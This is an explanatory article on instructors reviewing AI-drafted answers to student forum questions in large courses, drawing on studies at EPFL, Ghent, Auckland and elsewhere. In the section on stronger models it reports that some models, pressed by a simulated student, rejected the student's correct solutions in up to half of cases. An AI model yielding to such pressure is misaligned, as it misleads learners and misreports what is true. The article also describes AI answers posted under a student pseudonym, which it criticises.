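# Instructor review of AI answers to student questions in large courses

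## Student questions in large courses and the case for reviewed AI answers

Instructor review of AI answers is a way of running the question-and-answer forum of a large university course. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can write answers to questions) replies to a student's post, and an instructor or teaching assistant (TA), called the reviewer, checks the reply. Until then, the reply is called a draft answer. Some courses hold each draft back until the reviewer approves it, while others show it to students immediately and the reviewer checks it afterwards.

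### Course forums and the volume of questions

A course forum is a website where students post questions about lectures, exercises and deadlines, and staff or classmates reply. Piazza and Ed are widely used. *Student Usage of Q&A Forums* (Sibia, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues, 2023) describes a forum in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto. Students could post under their own names, hide their names from classmates, or write privately to staff. Code that counted towards a grade had to go in a private post so that other students could not copy it. Moderators made other private posts public when they saw no need for privacy, because one public reply can help everyone with the same question.

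In Sibia and colleagues' survey, students mostly cared about their own questions and wanted staff to answer them. One student chose the forum because "I am for sure going to get the correct answer". That expectation makes the accuracy of every reply more important, since a reply on the official forum appears to come from the course, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Some forums tie each question to a piece of course material. At EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, every paragraph and exercise in the online Calculus I notes has its own discussion space (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, 2026). At Ghent University, students learning Python attach questions to the code they have submitted. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) reproduces one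 exchange from September 2023. At 23:38 a student wrote that their program's answers were always close but never right, and three minutes later a staff member replied that the program converted its angles to radians but never used the results.

One such question takes a few minutes to answer, but the Ghent course received 1,140 in one semester of 2023–24. In Toronto, 454 forum users asked 4,404 questions in autumn 2020, nearly ten each, though a larger class asked only 3,218 the following year. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (Lin, 2020) reports that very large computer science courses at Berkeley could collect tens of thousands of forum posts in a semester.

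Questions are harder to keep up with because they arrive unevenly. In autumn 2025, the EPFL course had 610 students, and 154 of them had used the forum by late November. They had asked 569 questions, or about nine a day, but the daily count ranged from 0 to 27. It spiked before homework and quiz deadlines, and the forum was also busy at weekends. In an earlier year, EPFL students posted nearly 700 questions during three weeks of exam preparation, or about 33 a day. A team staffed for an ordinary week would have fallen badly behind.

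Before language models, staff had other ways to manage student questions. Experienced Berkeley TAs kept a separate thread for each homework question, moved duplicate questions into it, and maintained an index to help students find earlier answers. A course with enough staff could also reply quickly. In Toronto, dedicated staff answered over 90% of questions, in four minutes on average. A graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania is probably closer to what most students experience. Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues found in *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning* that its staff took a median of 7.09 hours to reply in the year before they introduced an AI assistant, and wrote 62% of their posts outside business hours.

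Forum traffic has fallen in some places. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, counted 1,239 posts from a programming class of 619 at Virginia Tech in autumn 2023, and 334 from a class of 442 two years later, a fall from two posts per student to about 0.75. They cannot say what caused the fall, but students' use of their own chatbots is an obvious possibility. Students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) said they turned to AI with questions they would once have asked classmates.

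If this decline in questions is general, it weakens the workload argument for reviewed AI answers but strengthens the argument for oversight. Many of the missing questions have presumably gone to chatbots, and Liu, Hoang and colleagues note in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) that educators rarely oversee those conversations. A forum that offers AI answers late at night, with instructors reviewing them, might bring some of those questions back.

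Instructors want students to have help on demand. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 instructors who had built AI tools for their own classes, and 84% mentioned on-demand help, for instance on evenings and weekends when no TA is around. In the trial, which covered 7,200 students, classes with these tools improved their exam scores by 0.26 standard deviations relative to classes without them. This result is a good reason to put effort into course-specific AI, but it isn't evidence about reviewing forum answers, because the tools were mostly tutors, practice generators and simulations.

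### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The text so far includes the prompt, which is everything the system supplies before the answer begins. Much of the work of building a forum assistant is deciding what to put in the prompt.

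An AI model usually needs more than the student's question to answer it well. Mitra, Miroyan and colleagues (2024) point out in *RetLLM-E* that forum questions depend on the institution, instructor and course, and that general-purpose models do poorly on them for this reason. For example, the Pennsylvania course is on educational data mining, and its students are supposed to test a model of student behaviour by holding out whole students, so that none of the people in the test data are also in the training data. ChatGPT would probably have told them to split the data without regard to who produced it, which is reasonable advice in general but wrong for this class.

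One remedy is retrieval: the system finds relevant course material and gives it to the model along with the question. Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues compare this to an exam with open notes. Their system, which used GPT-3.5, held 279 questions and answers based on earlier runs of the course. Software turned each stored answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A new question *q* went through the same conversion, and the system compared it with each stored answer *a* by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

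cos(*q*, *a*) = (*q* · *a*) / (|*q*| |*a*|)

A value near 1 means a close match. The model then rewrote the best match as a forum reply. If no stored answer scored at least 0.70, the model used its general knowledge instead.

Larger systems search more kinds of course material. *EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a Berkeley data science course with 1,204 students and 59 staff. Its model can choose among four collections: past forum answers, the textbook, the assignments with any solutions, and the course rules. The search can fail before the model starts its answer. A standard embedding method ranked the right passage first only 46% of the time. A method that followed the structure of the documents raised this to 78%, so the top result was still wrong for 22% of questions.

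No search is necessary when the forum already links questions to course material. The EPFL system passes along the paragraph or exercise under which the student posted. The Ghent system supplies the student's code, the line number of the question, the assignment, the failed tests and the warnings about coding style. Van Mullem and colleagues removed these items one at a time and found that each affected the quality of the answers except the line number.

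The prompt also includes instructions, such as EPFL's to give hints, avoid revealing a whole solution, and admit when unsure. Instructions make the model more likely to behave as intended, but they don't guarantee it. One professor in the 19-university trial complained, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details".

Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples, here past questions with the replies that staff gave. This adjusts the model's internal parameters so that similar replies become more probable. Fine-tuning suits style and notation better than facts, because a fine-tuned model can lose details from its training data, whereas retrieval supplies those details each time the model answers.

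### The EPFL model

Barghorn and colleagues fine-tuned a model and supplied it with context, working closely with the course's instructor, who has taught for more than 20 years. Over two semesters, students had asked more than 3,000 questions on the course site. The instructor had either answered each question or verified a reply drafted by a TA. Reviewing drafts was therefore already part of the course, and the new element was using AI to write them.

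After discarding questions about logistics and replies that were only links, the team translated the remaining 2,738 exchanges from French into English. They set 150 aside for testing and used the other 2,588 for fine-tuning, including 240 for checking progress. Staff replies tended to be brief, and the team did not want the model to learn to give short answers, so they had another AI model expand the replies into longer explanations and checked 200 of the results by hand.

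The team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, small enough for a university to run on its own machines. It went live on the forum at the start of the autumn 2025 semester. Its answers appeared almost immediately, and the instructor reviewed them afterwards, typically within a day. During the term the team added software to read photographs of students' notes, and a step that sorted questions by type so that each type got its own prompt. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the study's error rates will become outdated sooner than its observations of how an instructor handles AI answers.

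### Why fluency is no guide to accuracy

A language model writes one token at a time, and this process does not check whether a sentence is true. A hallucination, a confident statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources, therefore has the same grammar and assurance as the correct sentences around it.

One of the expanded replies that Barghorn and colleagues print as an example contains a subtle error. A student had asked how to find the infimum and supremum (the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound) of the sequence *aₙ* = (−1)ⁿ + 1/*n*. The AI-written explanation is orderly, with a heading for each step, and its final values, −1 and 1.5, are right. But it states that the sequence takes the value −1 at *n* = 1, when in fact *a₁* = −1 + 1 = 0 and the sequence approaches −1 without ever reaching it. The difference between a bound that a sequence reaches and one that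 it only approaches is a large part of what students have to learn about infima. This text was training material, but a reply to a student could contain the same error and read just as well.

Fine-tuning may also make wrong answers harder to spot. The EPFL instructors who rated the model's answers said that it had picked up the course's notation and familiar examples, and 64% of the 105 students in a later survey agreed that its style matched the instructor's. This familiarity makes correct answers easier to follow, but it also makes students more likely to believe wrong ones. The same instructors observed that the model's errors were usually subtle and that a student working alone might miss them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students, raises the same concern that misconceptions can harm students'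 learning without their noticing.

### The argument for review

If the text of an AI answer gives no warning that it may be wrong, someone has to check it, and the teaching staff are the natural candidates. Van Mullem and colleagues argue for a "teacher-in-the-loop" approach, in which the model drafts an answer and an educator edits it before the student sees it. They also show that drafting answers to all 1,140 questions from their course with Gemini 3 Flash would have cost $5.67, so almost the entire running cost of such a system is the reviewer's time.

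Barghorn and colleagues put the case most strongly in their ethics statement. They see no potential risk to students, because every student ends up with either an answer that the instructor has verified or one that the instructor has written. A conclusion that strong rests on five premises:

1. A competent reader can see the faults in a draft answer.
2. Reviewers do notice those faults.
3. Corrections arrive before the wrong answer has done harm.
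4. Drafting and checking together take less staff time than answering unaided.
5. An answer the reviewer approves is one that helps the student learn.

Reviewers may still miss errors they are able to recognize. Any calculus teacher who computes *a₁* will find the slip in the example above, but a tired TA on the fortieth draft of the evening may not compute it. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct or remove, would measure how often reviewers act on errors. Courses are more likely to have the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that reviewers let through unchanged, but a high acceptance rate could mean good drafts or careless reviewers.

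Some faults are also hard to see from the draft alone because they depend on what the student wants from the reply, such as a hint, a check of their work, or an explanation. One EPFL student asked whether an argument about a series was sufficient, then admitted to being "a little (a lot) lost" and asked what it even means to calculate. A reviewer has to work out which of these questions needs answering before judging whether the draft answers it.

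Whether a correction arrives in time depends on the student's deadline. A correction on Monday is little use to a student who handed in the homework on Sunday night. Holding drafts back until a reviewer approves them avoids this problem, but the student must again wait for a human.

Using AI answers may save less staff time than expected, because the replies staff write themselves are already short. Staff replies in the EPFL archive averaged about 90 tokens, or a few sentences, and an expert can often write that much faster than they can verify a page-long AI answer.

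The premise about learning would matter even if every draft were accurate. Staff can endorse (visibly mark as approved) a correct and complete solution that leaves the student with nothing to work out.

The argument needs all five premises, but two of them are in tension. Reviewers can most easily save time by reading less carefully, which makes them more likely to miss errors. A missed error may do more harm in an endorsed answer than in an unendorsed one, since students come to the forum for answers they don't need to doubt.

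## What makes an answer wrong

The case for instructor review depends on a competent reader being able to see what is wrong with a draft, and some faults are easier to see than others.

### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a statement that would be false in any course, such as an arithmetic error, a misquoted theorem, or a programming command that doesn't exist. A reviewer who knows the subject can find it from the draft alone.

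A draft can also be correct but answer a question the student didn't ask. One EPFL student had read the solution to an exercise and wanted to know where a factor of 1/2 came from. A correct new solution that never explains the 1/2 would not help that student. To catch this, the reviewer has to read the question as closely as the answer.

An answer can be accurate and on topic but still be the wrong kind of reply. One EPFL student asked for a hint because they could not find a known series to compare with the one in an exercise. A full solution would have left the student with no exercise to do. Students who want a yes or no also sometimes get a page of theory.

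Finally, an answer can be correct in general but wrong for the course. This is most obvious with deadlines and grading rules, but it also happens with notation and methods. For example, a student may lose marks for computing a limit with L'Hôpital's rule, which relies on derivatives, if the course hasn't covered derivatives yet. Van Mullem and colleagues warn that AI answers sent straight to students may use concepts the class has not grasped, or terms and strategies that differ from the teachers'. Only someone who knows the course will notice these problems, so a newly hired TA may miss them.

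One draft can have several of these faults, and any of them can mislead a student. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in AI answers to scholarly questions, dropped "misleading" from its categories for that reason. The word describes an effect of many different errors, so it doesn't help a reviewer know what to look for.

### The EPFL ratings

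Barghorn and colleagues collected the most detailed human ratings of AI forum answers. Before their model went live, the course instructor chose 150 test questions meant to be representative and sorted them by difficulty. Easy questions need an answer of one or two sentences. Medium questions, the most common type, need an explanation that draws on several core concepts. Hard questions are deep conceptual questions that often go beyond the passage the student was reading.

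Five Calculus I instructors, with an average of 9.6 years of teaching experience, then rated the model's answers. All five rated the answers to the same 50 questions, and 25 questions had two raters. They rated each answer as fully correct, mostly correct or incorrect. A fully correct answer had to be free of conceptual errors, but raters could overlook a small arithmetic slip that did not affect understanding. They also rated completeness on three levels and relevance on four, from "clear and focused" to "unfocused/misleading". Next they decided what the student probably wanted (an explanation, a hint, verification, a correction, a full solution or a clarification) and judged how well the answer matched that intent. Last, they compared the answer with the one staff had originally given.

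| Judgement | Result for the 150 answers | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.3% fully correct, 12% mostly correct, 12.7% incorrect | 92% |
| Completeness | 64% complete, 14.7% partially complete, 21.3% incomplete | 86% |
| Relevance | 33.3% clear and focused, 43.3% wordy but relevant, 23.3% less focused or misleading | 62% |
| Match with student intent | 44.7% full, 55.3% partial or none | 90% |
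| Comparison with the staff answer | 36% as good or better, 64% worse | 86% |

Many correct answers did not fully match what the student was asking. Of all the answers, 113 were fully correct and 67 fully matched the student's intent, so at least 46, nearly a third of the total, contained sound mathematics that did not quite fit the request. Only 19 answers were incorrect. A reviewer who checked just the mathematics would have approved most of the answers that needed changing.

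The model did best when students wanted a long explanation. It did well on requests for explanations (49% of questions), corrections and full solutions, but poorly on requests for verification (24%), hints (9%) and clarifications.

Barghorn and colleagues print one such verification question. The limit comparison test compares two series by taking the ratio of their terms, *aₙ*/*bₙ*. If the ratio approaches a positive finite number, either both series converge or both diverge. A student asked whether the test also works with the ratio upside down. The instructor replied in 20 words that it does, and that flipping the ratio changes nothing because the aim is to see that the limit isn't zero. The model's reply also begins with "Yes". It then explains reciprocals, lists the cases where the limit is zero or infinite, repeats the yes as a conclusion, and warns again about zero and infinity. All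 of this is on topic, which is presumably why the rating scale has a level for answers that are wordy but relevant. But the extra text makes more work for a reviewer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, some wrong answers included background and speculation that hid the main error and made it harder to check.

The model's answers were most accurate and complete on medium-difficulty questions. On easy questions it tended to explain too much, and on hard ones it often recognised the topic but did not go deep enough. The expert raters also disagreed more about answers to hard questions, which most need expert judgement. They agreed on correctness for 87% of hard questions and 95% of medium ones, and on how the answer compared with the staff answer for 73% of hard questions and 90% of medium ones.

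These agreement figures are raw percentages, so they include some agreement by chance. Two raters who assigned correctness at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 60% of the time, well below the actual 92%. For relevance, random raters would agree about a third of the time, and the actual raters agreed only 62% of the time. They disagreed about whether extra detail supported the student or was clutter. TAs told to cut irrelevant material would probably each cut quite different things.

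The instructors said in interviews after the rating that errors were usually subtle. Nobody counted subtle and obvious errors separately, so it is unknown how many of the 12.7% of answers rated incorrect had subtle errors. The raters could also see a staff answer to the same question next to the model's. Errors that five instructors found this way might be harder for one TA to find on a live forum, where there is no staff answer to compare.

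Intent is harder to establish than correctness, because the raters had to infer it from a few lines of text. When Barghorn and colleagues later surveyed 105 students who had used the forum, 36% said they usually asked for hints to start an exercise, and 36% for hints to continue one. Students could give several answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% of test questions that the instructors classed as requests for a hint. Still, the gap suggests that some students who seem to be asking for an explanation want a hint, and a reviewer may misjudge such a question as easily as a model does.

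### The Bolzano–Weierstrass example

The model may have over-explained partly because it was trained on short staff answers that another AI model had expanded. The answer with the error at *a₁* is one of these expansions, and the original exchange shows that it had other problems besides the arithmetic.

The exercise concerns the sequence *aₙ* = (−1)ⁿ + 1/*n*. The student asked whether they could use the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to find its infimum and supremum, not what those values are. The theorem states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence (a selection of its terms, kept in order, that approaches a limit). The instructor replied that this is an existence theorem, so it guarantees that such a subsequence exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The proof constructs one from a superior or inferior limit, but is no more concrete than that.

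It was a good question, because the misunderstanding behind it leads to a wrong answer for this sequence. The even-numbered terms are 3/2, 5/4, 7/6 and so on, which approach 1. The odd-numbered terms are 0, −2/3, −4/5 and so on, which approach −1. Every convergent subsequence therefore converges to 1 or −1. A student who took these limits for the supremum and infimum would happen to get the infimum right, but the supremum is 3/2, the value of *a₂*.

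The AI expansion solves the exercise without using the theorem. It gets the two values from the even and odd terms, and ends with a remark that the theorem guarantees convergent subsequences but isn't necessary here.

The answer contains false statements, although the values in its last line are right. It makes an error at *a₁* and describes every odd-numbered term as negative, when the first term is not. A reviewer who looked only at the last line would approve it.

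It also doesn't answer the question. The student asked whether the theorem could be used for a certain purpose, and it can't. Calling the theorem unnecessary suggests that it would work but that there is a quicker way, so the student may keep the misunderstanding.

The reply is of the wrong kind as well. The student was still choosing a tool and received the finished exercise.

Nothing in the expansion visibly contradicts the course, but the expansion leaves out the instructor's pointer to the proof, a remark about superior and inferior limits. Many textbooks prove this theorem by repeatedly halving an interval, so the remark helps only students whose course proves it with those limits, and a mathematician from outside the course would not notice that it is missing.

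The team produced two expansions of each exchange, 5,176 in all, so the 200 they checked by hand were about 4% of the total. The expansions, which included reasoning steps, averaged 1,337 tokens, about 16 times as long as the staff answers. One printed example isn't enough to tell how often an expansion replaced an answer with a solution. But a model trained on pairs like this one learns to answer short questions with worked solutions, which the five instructors marked down. The model may already have done this before fine-tuning. The course instructor compared answers to 40 questions from models before and after fine-tuning and judged the later answers more consistent and better suited to teaching, so the expansions can't have done only harm.

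Other models have this problem too. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) analysed faults in tutoring dialogues written by mainstream models such as DeepSeek-V3. The most common fault, at 32.5%, was flawed scaffolding, or poorly judged support for the student's next step. Tangential replies that avoided what the student needed were second, at 25.8%.

### When staff answers fall short too

The EPFL raters used staff answers as the standard. At Ghent, Van Mullem and colleagues evaluated the staff's answers too. They drew 200 questions at random from the 1,140 in their Python course and removed 30 that contained personal information or made little sense. One expert wrote a reference answer for each of the remaining 170, identifying the problem and pointing towards a fix without giving complete code.

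A language model acting as a judge then scored each AI answer from 0 to 5 against the reference. A score of 3 or more meant the answer was fit to show a student. A 2 meant it missed at least two key points or buried them in unnecessary detail, and a 1 meant it was mostly irrelevant, misleading or incorrect. In a trial on 100 answers, the judge's score was within a point of an expert's about 92% of the time. The judge also scored the replies educators had written during the course. These existed for 134 of the questions; in the other cases, students had solved the problem themselves or no longer needed an answer.

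The educators averaged 2.925, and 65% of their replies scored 3 or more. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335, with 82% at 3 or more. Older and smaller models did worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3 or more on 59% of questions, and Gemma-27B, an open model from 2024, averaged 1.82. But all the latest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at the time of the study, except GPT-5 mini, beat the educators.

The scores seem too harsh on replies from teaching staff. Taken literally, they mean that about a third of those replies were unfit to show a student. But the judge saw only the two answers, not the student's question, so a one-sentence reply that solved the problem could lose marks for leaving out other points in the expert's answer.

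The reference answers were not perfect either. In the exchange about angles, the student's program converted degrees to radians but never used the results. The educator and the expert both told the student to store the converted values. An AI answer gave the same advice and added that the final distance should be rounded, not truncated. The judge and a human expert both treated this addition as unnecessary and gave the answer 4 out of 5. But it addressed a second bug that the educator and the expert had left out. The assignment requires the distance to the nearest whole kilometre, and the student's program cuts off the decimals. With the angles fixed, the distance in the assignment's example comes to about 8,947.9 km, so the program would print 8947, while the test's expected output is 8948.

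When human answers vary this much in quality, it helps to judge accuracy and completeness by different standards. Staff shouldn't approve a false statement from a model on the grounds that people make mistakes too. The fair way to judge completeness is to compare the answer with what the student would otherwise have received, which at Ghent was often a brief reply from someone busy. Gemini 3 Flash did well by that standard.

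An average score is still a poor basis for skipping review. If 18% of drafts were below standard all semester, that would be about 200 of the 1,140, and the scores don't show how many of those contained something false. A terse reply from a TA also tends to prompt a follow-up question, which a long, confident wrong answer may not.

### Error rates in other courses

Liu and colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines counted false statements more directly. In spring 2024, they sampled 600 conversations with a GPT-4 course assistant, 200 from each of three computing courses. They judged 92.33% of the responses correct and helpful, 2.17% (about 13) erroneous, and 5.5% (about 33) unhelpful or not closely related to the question. The imbalance between false and unhelpful answers was similar to the one at EPFL. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant, so an outside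 team might have been stricter.

Nearly half of the erroneous answers were miscalculations. In one, the last step should have given 7.9552 × 10⁻³⁹ and the assistant gave 1.4657 × 10⁻³⁸, a mistake that nobody would notice without redoing the sum. The rest were conceptual. One answer misread the formula for effective access time, which is how long a computer takes on average to fetch data when some of it sits in a fast store called a cache. If the data is in the cache a fraction *h* of the time, and the cache and main memory take times *c* and *m*, the course's formula is

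EAT = *hc* + (1 − *h*)(*c* + *m*)

The second *c* is there because the computer looks in the cache before it goes to main memory. Some courses use a simpler version without it. If *h* = 0.9, *c* = 10 nanoseconds and *m* = 100 nanoseconds, the formula gives 20 nanoseconds with the second *c* and 19 without it. A reviewer from another university might well approve an answer of 19.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined a task that should have been easier, because GPT-4 received the correct solutions to the statistics exam along with the students' answers. Even so, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%) contained an error. One researcher read all the feedback, and a second checked only what the first had flagged, so the true figure could be higher. But they defined errors broadly, including anything that might confuse a first-semester student.

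Most of the errors affected students who needed help. Feedback contained an error 11% of the time when the student's answer was wrong, compared with 2.6% when it was right. This is probably because feedback on a right answer can simply confirm it, while feedback on a wrong answer has to identify the mistake. Forum questions are more like wrong answers, since students tend to post when they are stuck.

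The errors were also concentrated. GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 exam tasks, while two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one of these, the exam had introduced a new table and GPT-4 kept using the old one. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A reviewer who finds an error like these can expect to see it again in other answers about the same exercise.

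Several mistakes concerned the course more than the subject. Students had learned two ways to calculate chi-squared, a measure of how far two variables are from being independent. The usual way compares each observed count *O* with the count *E* expected under independence:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

The lecturer recommended a shortcut that skips the expected counts. In 14 cases, the feedback contained the shortcut formula but an explanation of the longer method. Both methods are valid, so the formula and the explanation would each have passed if checked separately. In another 10 cases, students correctly wrote that spending rose by 0.3021 euros, but their answers were marked as wrong in the feedback because the model solution gave the increase as 30 cents.

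Most students would see that 0.3021 euros is about 30 cents and be more annoyed than misled, unlike students who received a convincing explanation of the wrong concept.

The error rates in these studies (2% for the course assistant, 7% for the exam feedback and 13% for the EPFL model) can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ so much. Newer models have also overtaken all the ones tested.

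### What stronger models have improved

Models now make far fewer false statements on textbook problems. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs. The weakest model solved 64.5% and the best 97%. They cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of a set of engineering exam questions in statics, the branch of mechanics that covers trusses.

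The models were also good at finding mistakes in students' work. The researchers wrote software to generate solutions with a planted error, either wrong signs in an equation for turning forces or tension confused with compression. The models found between 90.4% and 100% of these errors and named the right step. Real students' work is messier and has more kinds of mistake.

Some models did much worse when the work was right and the student doubted it. The simulated student insisted that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had solved correctly on their own, the models rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases. Apostolakis and colleagues did not try the same solutions with a neutral question, so some of this may be a general tendency to find fault. Either way, about a quarter of forum questions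 may be requests to check something, so a reviewer should be wary of a draft that agrees with a student's doubts about their own work.

A model that solves mathematics problems well can still misread a student's question. The fine-tuned EPFL model scored 93% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but its replies fully matched the student's intent on fewer than half of the forum questions.

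Even the strongest models of late 2026 sometimes answer a more familiar question than the one asked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong responses, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In the Bolzano–Weierstrass expansion, a standard exercise about a sequence similarly replaced an unusual question about a theorem. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, so their figures show which kinds of mistake persist, but not how often they would occur in a course.

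Images remain the models' clearest weakness. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong responses, and reading text in images, which people find easy, was among the models' least accurate skills. More reasoning time helped little on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got four versions of a question right on four attempts each. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon improved only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks, compared with 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

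When students photograph their notes, an answer can be wrong because the AI misread the photograph. On the EPFL forum, one model turns the photograph into a written description, and a second model answers from that text. The team chose the first model because the university's shared computers already ran it, though it was not specially built to read text in images. If it reads 2ⁿ as 2*n*, the second model may write a correct answer to a different exercise. A reviewer who checks only the mathematics will miss the error, so the only safe method is to open the photograph.

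AI may be least accurate on the work of the students who most need help. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) reports that image-reading models do worse on work by struggling students and misdiagnose the students' errors.

### What only the instructor knows

Better instructions to the AI can reduce replies of the wrong kind. Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried several ways to improve GPT-4o's feedback on a statistics exam. They judged the feedback by the kinds of help it included, not by its accuracy. Carefully written instructions gave the best balance of quality and cost, while fine-tuning took far more resources and had no clear advantage. However, someone must first decide what the instructions should ask for. Whether a student may see a full solution, for example, depends on the exercise's purpose and whether it is graded, which the instructor decides.

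On the live EPFL forum, too, the instructor usually deleted answers because they were unsuitable for the student, and seldom because they were factually wrong. Some were too complicated, and others misinterpreted the question. A stronger model might interpret questions better, but it would still need information about how much the class could follow that week.

Retrieval can supply much of what is particular to a course, such as its notation, rules and past answers, but only if someone has written it down. If a lecturer announces an extension in class on Monday and updates the website on Tuesday, every answer about the deadline drafted between the two will be wrong, even though it matches the course files.

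## Checking answers before students see them

If the AI gives students the old deadline after the lecturer has announced an extension, a TA who heard the announcement could correct the answer in seconds. If TAs reviewed answers before release, students would never see the wrong date.

### From question to published answer

After a student posts a question, courses differ in how they request a draft. Berkeley's data science course uses a system called Edison. Mittal and colleagues report that in spring 2024 students could opt in to AI help when they posted, and a TA then read the question and decided whether to ask for a draft. At Purdue University, drafting is automatic. *BoilerTAI* (Sinha, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that regularly checks the forum for unanswered questions and drafts replies.

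The next step is retrieval, which gives the model course material to use in its answer. Wang and Lawrence (2025), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested its effect on 241 questions from four computing courses. They scored correctness from 0 to 1 by comparing the statements in each answer with those in a reference answer. Without course material, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on general questions but averaged 0.32 on questions that depended on the course. Adding the material helped, but scores on the course-specific questions remained lower. Sometimes the files didn't contain the answer, and sometimes the search didn't find it.

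Answers that an instructor has already given to similar questions are especially useful for drafting new answers. Wang and Lawrence tested this with 723 AI-written variations on questions already in their collection. The matches were very good, though this test is easier than handling a live forum. An answer approved now can therefore also help with next year's drafts, but any error the reviewer missed can carry over into them.

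The model then writes the draft, and the system shows it only to staff. On Ed, the draft can be a staff-only comment. According to Ed's guide for instructors, these comments appear in the student's thread, where only staff can see them, marked with a red label.

The reviewer can publish the draft as is, edit it, ask for another one, or write a reply from scratch. In BoilerTAI, a TA who asks for another draft can forbid code, change the level of detail, have the model take its earlier responses into account, or type a new instruction. If a draft is correct but gives away the solution, asking for a version without code may be quicker than rewriting it by hand.

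Systems also differ in whose name they put on the published answer. BoilerTAI posts it as the TA's own. Others label it as a bot's, and one posts it under a pseudonym that makes it look like a classmate's.

### AIDA at Auckland

Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2024), in *Oversight in Action*, give the fullest account of an instructor working this way. They built AIDA, the AI Discussion Assistant, on GPT-4 and added it to the Ed forum of a second-year Java course at the University of Auckland for the first six weeks of a 12-week term. Of the course's 307 students, 105 wrote 277 posts. Students could withdraw from the study by deleting their posts, and 253 remained. The instructor used AIDA to answer 95 of those, or 38%.

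The instructor controlled AIDA by typing commands as comments on a student's post. The software hid each command from students and carried it out.

| Command | Effect | Share of the instructor's requests that included it |
|---|---|---|
| #help | Lists the five most relevant earlier posts and the five most relevant pieces of course material | 34% |
| #reply | Drafts an answer, with any extra instructions the instructor types | 66% |
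| #related | Gives the model chosen course material for the draft | 11% |
| #prev | Gives the model chosen earlier posts for the draft | 6% |
| #anon | Posts the answer as if an anonymous student had written it | 50% |

One student asked when a lecture recording would appear. The instructor suspected someone had asked this before, so they ran #help, picked three earlier posts from the list, and published the resulting draft unchanged. Another student asked for clarification on a detail of an assignment. The draft answer was long and included a code example, which the instructor deleted because the student hadn't asked for code.

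About three-quarters of the #reply commands included no retrieved material (neither #related nor #prev), so the model had only the student's question and any instructions the instructor added. This hardly mattered for general questions about Java. But the instructor also complained that #help returned too much, that picking the right items was cumbersome, and that some earlier posts contained a question with no proper answer. A busy reviewer will probably skip a retrieval step that takes this much effort.

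### Answering as an anonymous classmate

The instructor used #anon in about three-quarters of the requests for a draft. Qiao and colleagues wanted the forum to feel like a place where students help one another, and thought students would talk more freely with someone who seemed to be a peer. Students knew the forum had an AI module but not which posts came from it. Staff could presumably tell, since anonymous posts on Ed hide the poster's name from classmates but not from staff, according to the University of Auckland's *Ed Discussion* guide.

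Ed gives each anonymous poster a name, such as "Anonymous Kangaroo", that stays the same throughout a thread. AIDA's answers appeared under these names, and students sometimes replied with a follow-up question. The instructor often wanted to answer in a sentence of their own but had to use the same name, so they had AIDA draft an anonymous answer, deleted nearly all of it and typed their sentence in its place. Some of the "AI" posts, which looked like they came from a student, were therefore written by an instructor.

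Posting checked answers under a student pseudonym such as Anonymous Kangaroo loses part of the value of review, whatever it does for the atmosphere. Students have no reason to trust such an answer more than a classmate's guess, so they don't get the reassurance that an instructor's check could give them. They may also overestimate how much their classmates help each other. But a mistake that slips through would probably do less harm, since students expect their classmates to be wrong sometimes.

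### What the edit counts leave out

Qiao and colleagues used text-comparison software to count the edits, both additions and removals, between each draft the instructor adopted and the version students saw. Over half of the adopted drafts had fewer than 10 edits, including some with none, and very few had a large number. Most edits were removals, which suggests that the drafts usually contained what the student needed along with unneeded material.

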